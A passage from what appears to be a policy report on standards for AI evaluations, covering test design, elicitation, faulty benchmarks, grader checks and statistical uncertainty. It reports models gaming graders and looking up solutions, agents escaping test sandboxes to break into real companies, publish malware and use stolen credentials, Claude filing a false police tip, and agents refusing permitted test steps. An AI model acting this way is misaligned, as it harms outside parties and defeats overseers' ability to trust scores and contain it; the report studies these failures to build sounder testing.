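The Code partly avoids the problem. Its risk tiers, which developers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, must refer to the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates. Developers still have to consider the rest of the analysis, but a capability score can largely determine whether they release the model.

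### Eight types of evaluation

Each type of test suits some claims better than others. The cost rankings below are rough, because a large agent test can cost more than a small trial with people.

| Type | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark: fixed items with automatic scoring | The model gets a certain share of such items right | A product built on the model works well, or its users succeed | Low |
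| Agent tasks: the system works through many steps with tools in a closed environment | The system can do such jobs by itself with this set-up | No other set-up would do better | Low to medium |
| Expert assessment: specialists probe the model or judge its output | The output is accurate, or dangerous, by professional standards | Beginners could use the output, or failures are rare | Medium to high |
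| Safeguard tests: testers try to get past refusals and filters | The safeguards withstand these attacks at this level of effort | No attack will work, or the underlying model is harmless | Medium to high |
| Propensity tests: the model has a chance to misbehave | The model tends to act in a certain way in these situations | It will act the same way in new situations or when it detects no test | Low to medium |
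| Human uplift trial: people attempt a task with or without the model | Access to the model changes these people's results by a certain amount | Other people, or the same people with more time, would gain equally | High |
| Open-world test: the system attempts a long task in real conditions | The system managed this at least once outside the laboratory | It would succeed at a particular rate | High |
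| Field monitoring: the developer tracks use and incidents after release | Certain problems occur in real use | Problems that nobody reported did not occur | Medium, but continuing |

Benchmarks are popular mainly because they require few resources. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end chips for their whole study. The Code, by contrast, describes at least 20 working days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing most evaluations. NIST acknowledges in its benchmark draft that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective, but finds them particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

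A benchmark of the model alone can miss faults in a product built on it. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that invents a refund policy. No general knowledge test would reveal that error, because the policy is specific to one company. The institute recommends tests that reflect the system's actual use, such as having a medical documentation tool summarize consultations instead of answering multiple-choice questions. It considers human graders the most reliable but too slow for large tests, so it suggests combining fixed rules for objective criteria with AI graders for more subjective ones.

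Field monitoring can detect effects that no laboratory test covers. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, has a monitoring stage where evaluators check whether the controls introduced after an evaluation work as intended. It also treats the people who test a system as experts on their own situation, and their findings can supplement large automated tests.

Most of these tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. One successful break-in proves that the ability exists, but a hundred failures may only mean that the tester used poor prompts or gave the agent too little time. Yet safety claims are usually that a model cannot do something, or that people won't be able to use it for a particular purpose. A standard should therefore require more evidence from a developer that reports that its model failed at a task than from one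 that reports that it succeeded, starting with a record of how hard the testers tried.

### Three rules for choosing tests

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 bases the choice of tests on risk. Testers list what could go wrong with the system's data, model, inputs, outputs and decisions, and with how people develop and operate it. They rate each risk by likelihood and consequence, rank the risks, and choose a response to each. The response can be a particular kind of test, a review of the data without running the system, or no test at all if another measure works better. The specification also adds two stages to ordinary software testing, one for data quality and one for the model by itself. Both usually come before testers check how the parts work together.

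Testers "shall" determine an appropriate response to each risk that testing can address and document the testing under an existing software standard. This lets an auditor trace a test back to the risk behind it. But the organisation rates its own risks, and a low rating justifies less testing.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) starts from an organisation's objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. Under the framework, an organisation designs its own "TEVV-Athlon", in which a set of "Events" and "Tools" produces data on "Blocks" related to the concepts it wants to measure. The four stages, as Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists them, are:

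1. articulate and organise
2. define and construct
3. apply and measure
4. synthesise and interrogate

The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. According to Marks, a consultant on risk and compliance, it recommends several complementary methods and warns of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people treat it as a target. Marks considers this flexibility a strength but worries that compliance departments will turn the framework into a checklist anyway. The flexibility also makes developers' results harder for a regulator to compare.

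The Code limits developers' choice of risks, since cyber offence and three other risks are always on the list. Its examples of methods are question sets, task-based tests, benchmarks, red teaming, uplift studies, simulations, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have a harmful trait) and stand-ins for tests that would involve classified material. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that suit the risk and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. However, the Code does not specify which methods to use for which claims. A developer could leave out an uplift study for cyber offence, arguing that benchmarks and red teaming are enough, and the AI Office would have to explain why that was inappropriate.

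The ISO/IEC approach comes closest to a usable rule because it links every test to a reason for running it. Combining it with the Code's compulsory risks would make it harder for developers to dismiss a problem by rating it as low risk. A standard would still need to require a type of test that could prove the claim wrong.

### Choosing tests for a claim about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model gives novices no significant help with cyberattacks. Nobody can test this claim until the developer defines "novice", "significant", "help" and "cyberattack", and says whether the claim covers the model alone or the product with its safeguards. A better version would be: "Adults with no security training who use the released chatbot for ten hours break into a small company's network at most five percentage points more often than similar adults with ordinary internet access."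 The five-point limit is the developer's acceptance criterion.

This claim covers only part of the risk. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes both making attacks easier for newcomers and making them more damaging. A model might give newcomers little help but still make an experienced gang much faster. The developer therefore needs separate claims about skilled attackers and about attacks that the model carries out by itself.

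It makes sense to begin with the test that takes the least work and could still settle whether a model gives beginners much help with hacking. If the model fails even easy hacking exercises after serious attempts at elicitation, it probably can't help them much. The exercises should include explaining and troubleshooting, since beginners need those most. A high score wouldn't settle whether the model can help them. The most advanced models probably won't be ruled out this way, given that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026.

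Next, the tester should run agent tasks. A novice with a capable agent may not have to learn anything, so the tester should give the agent the kind of vague instructions a beginner would write. If the agent regularly breaks into the practice network with only those instructions, the bare model clearly gives novices significant help. The developer can then skip an expensive trial of the bare model and focus on testing whether the released product's safeguards prevent that help.

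The Code requires testers to match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Even beginners can copy jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) that experts have posted online, so the safeguard tests should include published jailbreaks as well as prompts beginners would come up with on their own.

An uplift trial with the released product is the only direct test of the claim. NIST's November draft covers such trials. A small trial that found no difference between the groups would not be enough to support the claim. With 40 people in each group and two successes in each, the true difference could plausibly be about ten percentage points in either direction, which is twice the limit in the claim. The developer would need to run a larger trial or weaken the claim.

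Experts can check whether the practice network resembles those of real small companies, and read the transcripts to see how close the unsuccessful beginners came. The developer can't run an open-world trial, because beginners would be attacking real businesses. It doesn't need a broad set of propensity tests for this claim, since a person directs the attack. It should still check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, because that could hide help the model would give in real use.

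After release, the developer can search malware collections, public forums and incident reports for signs that beginners are using the model in attacks. Finding none would be weak support for the claim, since attackers hide their methods. A few confirmed cases would be a good reason to re-examine the trial, including its ten-hour limit, which real attackers don't have. They wouldn't refute the claim, though, because those beginners might have succeeded without the model.

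## Running automated tests and agent tests

In that plan, the hacking exercises and the agent tasks run mostly without people. Seemingly minor choices about prompts, tools and grading can change their scores a great deal. AI 800-2, NIST's draft on benchmarks, is written mainly for the technical staff who make these choices and covers selecting tests, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers elicitation in more detail.

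### From protocol to final run

The tester first writes a protocol that specifies the test items, the prompt wording, how to query the model and how to score it. The Network wants the scoring to be the same for every model. It allows more freedom over prompts, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are weak evidence of what that model could do. A company comparing how well two models work with its existing prompt should keep that prompt fixed, while a regulator measuring the most each model can do needs the best prompt for each.

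After the elicitation experiments, the tester writes the test code and numbers each version, so that anyone can trace a result to the exact test that produced it. Software frameworks such as Inspect and Moonshot handle queries, errors and logging, so the tester has fewer chances to introduce bugs.

The tester tries a few items before the full run. Suppose an agent test has 500 tasks and the agent's file editor doesn't work. A trial of ten tasks would expose the fault at about 2% of the full cost. The Network recommends alternating between small and larger runs until the test works, and only then running everything.

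The tester should keep complete logs of each run, including what the model received, what it answered, how the test environment responded and, if another AI model did the grading, how it reached each grade. Every log needs a label identifying the run as debugging, tuning or final. Without labels, a developer could present a lucky debugging run as the final result, and an auditor would struggle to notice.

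Testers continue debugging throughout the run, recording each fault they find and deciding whether to rerun the affected items. The Network advises them to read transcripts, particularly those of failed runs and odd outputs. Testers should read a sample of both failed and successful runs. If they read only failures, they will mostly find faults that lowered the score, because the faults that raised it are in the successful runs.

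The Network phrases all of this as "should". Several points would work as "shall", because an auditor can easily check whether the logs exist and are labelled, and whether the protocol was written before the final run.

### Elicitation and the three-way split

A model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from earlier studies. In some agent tests, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. In cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as testers let them process ten or a hundred times more text.

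Elicitation means removing such obstacles, mostly by trial and error. The tester runs a few items, reads the answers, guesses what went wrong, changes something and tries again. The change might be a clearer instruction, a different answer format or a higher reasoning effort, which lets the model think for longer. The Network asks testers to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results.

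After many rounds of this, a prompt may suit the practice items better than it suits the subject as a whole. The Network therefore recommends dividing the items into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for reading answers by hand and seeing how the model behaves
- a tuning set of roughly 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set of roughly 20–30%, for the reported score alone

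Testers should not look at the evaluation set until they have finished tuning. The Network says that failing to keep the final items separate from those used for tuning is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts that are all equally good, and the model would solve half of all possible items with any of them. On 100 items, luck typically moves a score by about five points, since √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05. If the 20 scores vary independently, the highest will on average be about 1.87 times that distance above the true value:

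50 + 1.87 × 5 ≈ 59

The tester picks the prompt with the highest score and reports 59%, although that prompt is no better than the others. On new items, it would score about 50%. The inflation is usually smaller with real prompts, because they share the same items and their scores tend to move together. But it grows with every extra prompt the tester tries.

The split leaves small benchmarks with too few tasks for a precise final score. Cybench, a popular set of hacking challenges, has 40 tasks, so only 8 to 12 would remain for the final score. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. The absolute number of tuning items is usually what matters, so a very large benchmark can keep most of its items for the final score. For a small one, tuning on similar tasks from elsewhere may be better.

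The split also protects only against scores that are too high, which would benefit a company advertising a coding tool. A developer claiming that its model can't help with cyberattacks gains from a score that is too low, and can get one by doing very little elicitation. The record of how hard the testers tried should therefore include the prompts, tools and budgets they discarded.

### Settings to record

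Two testers can run the same items on the same model and honestly report different scores. Most of the settings below come from the Network's document.

| Setting | What to record | How it can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version | A later version may behave differently under the same name |
| Provider | Who ran the model, and known details such as how much text it could take in | Providers sometimes run the same model with different abilities |
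| Sampling | Temperature and similar controls on randomness | Answers vary between runs, even at a temperature of zero |
| Reasoning effort | The level chosen | More effort generally raises both scores and costs |
| Attempts | Number per item, and the rule for combining them | Counting any success gives a much higher score than requiring success every time |
| Tools and limits | Tools, surrounding software, and caps on steps, time and text | A missing tool or an early cut-off can look like a lack of ability |
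| Safeguards | On or off, and any attempts to get around them | A refusal may count as a failure |
| Grading | Scoring rules and the version of any AI grader | A stricter grader gives lower scores |
| Test code | Version and prompt templates | Others can't repeat the test without them |

The rule for attempts can make an especially large difference to the result, so a percentage reported without it is close to meaningless. If an agent succeeds at a task in 80% of independent attempts, it will succeed at least once in five tries almost every time, but in all five only about 33% of the time.

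### Leaked items, easy tests and degraded models

Contamination occurs when test items leak into training data, as probably happened with GSM8K. Test creators can reduce it by keeping the questions or answers private. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started AITE, an evaluation programme that uses test data developers have not seen. It will first cover models that handle both images and text.

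Outsiders can't check private test items for mistakes. A reasonable compromise would be to let an independent reviewer inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement, and to publish the review.

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them. If five models score between 96% and 98%, the differences may come from a few badly written questions. The Network tells evaluators of the most advanced models to check for this before choosing a test. A saturated test can still show that a model has an ability, but not how far that ability extends, so it is a poor basis for claiming that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

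The model may also perform worse than it should without the tester realizing, because a provider has compressed it to save money or software formats its prompts wrongly. Testers who host a model themselves are particularly at risk. The Network advises comparing results on the exploratory set with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap. But the exploratory set has only two to five items, so this comparison will reveal only a severe problem. Running a larger, well-known benchmark first would be safer.

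### Faulty tasks

Agent tests are harder to build than question sets, because each task needs a working environment and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on a study of 17 benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won academic awards, and on faults that others had reported.

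The checklist has three parts. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader records a success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including known flaws and statistical significance. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effects of some of these faults.

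| Benchmark | Subject | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline part | Customer service | Some tasks are meant to be impossible, and doing nothing passes them | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Software development | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers in the data but not its shape or layout | Scores about 31 points too high |
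| WebArena | Using websites | The grader accepts irrelevant text and some empty answers | Scores 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome part | Using a computer | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | One leading agent's score 28 points too low |

On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The same benchmark can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 models on its airline tasks and found errors in 25 of the 50. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The researchers scored each model by how often it would succeed in all five attempts at a task. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

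These figures imply that models averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were nearly impossible to pass. But the researchers had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks always raises the average. The 25 remaining tasks may also be easier than the other 25 would be if repaired. So 40% is a better estimate of ability on valid tasks than 20.8%, but it is not necessarily the score that a fully repaired benchmark would give.

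Repairing a benchmark can lower scores just as sharply. Zhu and colleagues used their checklist on CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. For one type of attack, the grader gave credit whenever a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. That mistake alone inflated performance by 32.5%. The researchers also found a shortcut in the environment after seeing trial runs in which agents always passed. Closing it lowered success rates by 10%.

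The most useful requirement here is for the test's creator to supply a program that solves each task. If the program fails, the task is broken. Running an agent that does nothing is an equally easy check for the opposite problem, and any task it passes needs another look. Neither check finds every fault, but together they would have caught several of those in the table.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

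SWE-bench Verified, for a time one of the most prominent coding benchmarks, had several of these problems. Agents try to repair real past bugs from open-source software, and tests check their repairs. The benchmark is called "Verified" because people had checked those tests by hand, but agents could still pass 5.2% of the tasks without a correct repair, according to an analysis that Zhu and colleagues cite. Correcting for such errors would have changed 24% of the top 50 places on the leaderboard.

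In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). A model could therefore score higher by remembering answers, or lose points for a correct fix that the tests did not anticipate.

The tests were also lenient. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed. *FrontierCode 2.0* describes a successor benchmark that grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched it in October 2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's comparison, at 49.1%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, so the benchmark can still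 separate better models from worse ones. For it to last longer than its predecessor, its creators will have to keep its problems out of training data.

### Checking the automatic grader

Graders range from simple programs that look for an exact answer to AI models that follow a written scoring guide. Even simple rules can produce misleading scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable on one agent test, and an overly strict rule for numerical answers that had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.5's results on another. AI graders can handle varied wording, but they may favour long answers or answers from models similar to themselves.

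The Network recommends comparing an automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows what this involves. Its authors include staff of the British and American government testing institutes. The method applies to any "scanner", a program or AI model that searches logs for a certain behaviour. The steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, read some of them, narrow the question, build the scanner, validate it and use the results.

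The team tried the method on Cybench, running each of the 40 tasks ten times. Scores were unexpectedly low. In the transcripts, the team found that agents had declined some steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway through, which may have lowered the scores. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few of these cases but missed many, because the models worded their refusals in many different ways. The team then had an AI model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

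On a validation set of 400 samples, the scanner agreed with a researcher's labels 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether the model had refused at all, it scored 0.998 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. During the check, the team found that the categories didn't cover some models' abandoning a task by claiming it was impossible, so it widened the definition of an indirect refusal.

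Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a single researcher supplied the labels. A scanner for deception or hidden reasoning could do much worse, so testers need to validate each scanner for its own purpose, and again when they change the AI model behind it. For subjective judgements, Dubois and colleagues recommend several human raters who don't know the scanner's results.

### Models that exploit loopholes

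Some scores are wrong because the model found a way around the task. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice. One form is "solution contamination", in which the model finds the answer in a source such as an online walkthrough. The other is "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task, for example by switching off the checks on its code.

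CAISI searched its past transcripts for successes that came from cheating. It found them in 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 4.8% on its internal version of CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents looked up newer code in 0.1% of logs and disabled checks in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

If a model appeared to solve 20% of the tasks, a cheating rate of 4.8% would make nearly a quarter of its successes false. Cheating also varies between models, which makes comparisons unfair. On Cybench, NIST identified three solutions that GPT-5 had found online and one that o3 had found online, but no such cases among the other models it tested.

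The rates could be higher for current systems, since GPT-5 is more than a year old. The CAISI write-up describes an experiment in which other researchers made versions of common benchmarks that could not be solved honestly. NIST noted that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally cheated more. In another group's test, blocking a website that hosted many benchmarks reduced a model's performance by about 15%.

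Kirgis and colleagues argue that shortcuts matter even when an agent gets the right answer, because a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. An agent that finds a bug fix in a later version of the code can't do that when the bug is new. A correct final answer can also hide harm along the way. On τ-bench, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking company policy about four times as often.

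CAISI suggests closing the loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing on what agents may do in each benchmark, including whether they may search the web. It also recommends using AI tools to help people review more transcripts. In its own system, several AI reviewers rate from 1 to 10 how confident they are that a transcript contains cheating, and NIST reported the cases with an average rating of 5 or more. NIST said the system became more reliable when the reviewers could see the intended solution.

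Reading logs costs money, and an AI reviewer can make mistakes. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that finding a specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is worth more than extra runs. That seems right for agent tests where loopholes are this common. A developer should at least report how it searched for cheating, how many successes it rejected, and the score with and without those successes.

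### Why agent tests need containment

An agent that looks for a way around its task may also reach real systems. OpenAI models taking CyberGym, a test of whether models can find software vulnerabilities, escaped the test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of these runs led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. All six involved an environment from Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open.

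In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company. An unreleased research model broke into an application at a third organisation.

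The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real and continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic cautioned that these were isolated cases rather than a controlled comparison.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester could watch hundreds of runs and see nothing wrong. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until late July, and the two victims it had reached by then had noticed nothing. A later search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents in total, all in evaluations from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

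In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, it reported that Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after a transcript was edited to make it clearer that the situation was real, though the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm. The company also pointed out that the models had never tried to hide evidence and had sometimes tried to stop. Like OpenAI, it arranged for METR to review its incidents, according to Fortune (2026).

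The September result makes it hard to blame only the faulty set-up. So does a separate case that UK AISI reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test where the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Checking that the environment was sealed would not have prevented those actions.

Another experiment links these incidents to loopholes in training tasks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to complete its task. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public models.

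In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt.
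- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that goes out of bounds.

Each practice addresses a past failure. In two of the three July incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Writing a program that solves each task, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends, would therefore improve safety as well as scores. Anthropic also wants testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". If a tester wrongly tells the model that it has no access, the model has a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

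These are one company's conditions for its partners. The Network's document also advises testers to isolate the environment and disable unnecessary internet access, but for a different reason, to prevent cheating. A standard for agent tests could adopt Anthropic's list as requirements with little rewriting, because an auditor can check most of the items from records.

It should not limit them to hacking tests. On 9 October, Anthropic (October 2026) reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia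 police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Testing offline makes results easier to reproduce, because saved copies of websites don't change, as the live sites in OSWorld did. It also makes the test less like real use, especially for agents whose job is to work on the web. Anthropic said in August that before any cyber test that needs the internet, it would work out with the evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went out of bounds. The same condition would make sense for any agent test on the live web. The tester would use an offline trial to prove that the monitor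 can stop the agent before it submits a form.

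## How certain a test score is

Even when the tasks work and the grader is accurate, a score depends partly on luck, because different questions would have given a different result and a second run might have too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators "should" report this uncertainty. A standard could easily make this a requirement ("shall"), because the basic calculation takes one line.

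### The margin around one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. The tester wants to know p, the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. The standard error is the typical distance between the score and p. For n unrelated questions marked right or wrong, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

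Testers don't know p, so they use the score in its place. For a model that scores 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points either way, so the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

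The formula works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true values. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the result is still uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which standard software can calculate. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%.

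Many agent tests are small. If a tester holds back ten Cybench tasks for the final score and the agent solves five, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%. That is too wide for most decisions, but a standard that requires testers to report intervals would at least make the uncertainty visible.

### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model scores 83% on a different set of 500 questions, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The standard errors of the two scores combine as √(1.8² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.5 points, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 4.8 points. The rival could be anywhere from 1.8 points worse to 7.8 points better, which is too wide a range to tell which model is stronger.

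Giving both models the same questions helps, because questions that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. Only the disagreements count. If the rival alone solves b questions and the first model alone solves c, then:

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 30 and c = 15, the rival still leads by three points, but the margin falls to 2.6. The interval is 0.4 to 5.6 points, which is reasonable evidence that the rival is better. How much the margin falls depends on how similar the models are. With b = 45 and c = 30, the lead is still three points, but the interval runs from −0.4 to 6.4.

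Miller calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it needs no extra testing. But it does need the result for every question, and developers often publish only totals. A standard could require them to share each question's number and whether the model answered it correctly, which they could do without revealing the questions.

### Related questions and repeated runs

The basic formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. In a reading test with ten questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of the ten wrong. If m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores within a group, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by a factor of:

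1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The margin of error grows by the square root of that, about 1.9, so for a score of 80% on 500 questions it rises from 3.5 points to 6.7. The 500 questions are then as informative as 135 unrelated ones.

These values are realistic. MGSM is a set of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. For Anthropic models' results on MGSM, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 1.88 times the simple one, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP but only 1.10 on RACE-H, though both are reading tests. A tester therefore has to calculate the correction for each benchmark, and should report the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

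Repeated runs raise the same problem. A tester who runs 500 questions ten times has 5,000 answers but only 500 questions, so entering n = 5,000 in the formula makes the score look far too certain. The right approach is to average the runs for each question first. Extra runs remove some of the randomness in the model's answers. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculated that four runs halve the score's variance but that no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, so reducing it further requires more questions.

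### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

A tester may want to know how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, or how well it would do on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. If a model always gives the same answers and gets 400 of 500 questions right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 3.5 points, because the model might have done better or worse on other questions.

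A simple average gives similar estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but its usual interval is valid only for generalized accuracy and is too wide for benchmark accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work. A developer could fairly say that one model in such a pair did better on GPQA-Diamond, but not that it is better at science questions of that kind.

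Keller and colleagues also tried generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), which are common in other fields but rare in AI testing. A simple average treats all questions alike. A GLMM estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is, using everyone's answers together. In simplified form:

log(P/(1 − P)) = ability − difficulty

P, the chance of a correct answer, is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. The GLMM treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider population, so it can estimate generalized accuracy.

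On GPQA-Diamond, the simple average gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy. Averaging several runs per question narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further, while the estimates changed little. The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong, or different questions may be hard for people and for models.

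Another use is to separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on each question, but their scores varied more from one question to the next. A tester who wants a more precise score on that task should mostly add questions. Repeated runs would help more on the logic task.

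A GLMM relies on more assumptions than an average, and if they are wrong, its narrow interval could be misleading. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions. No method can turn questions picked for convenience into a random sample. A standard should not require GLMMs yet, but it should require testers to state which kind of accuracy they are reporting.

### Uncertainty from the choice of grader

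When an AI model does the grading, adding questions may not make the score much more certain. Messing (2026) studied AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with three AI judges in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and differences in how judges treated particular items accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. In applications to safety and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones.

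A bigger test can make the usual margin of error more misleading, because that margin leaves out variation between judges. Suppose, as an invented example, that switching judges typically moves the score by three points. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the usual margin is 3.5 points, but including variation between judges raises it to 6.8. With 5,000 questions, the usual margin shrinks to 1.1 points, which makes the test look three times as precise, but the full margin only falls to 6.0.

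Averaging over judges is a better use of money. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error on AILuminate by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one of each. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times that original cost. The wider intervals apply more broadly, because they allow for judges the tester didn't use. A developer that always uses the same panel can report a narrower interval if it states that the panel is fixed.

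### When graders disagree

Percentages can make agreement between graders look better than it is. About 94% of the AILuminate responses were safe. Two graders who each labelled 94% of responses "safe" at random would agree 89% of the time without reading anything. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

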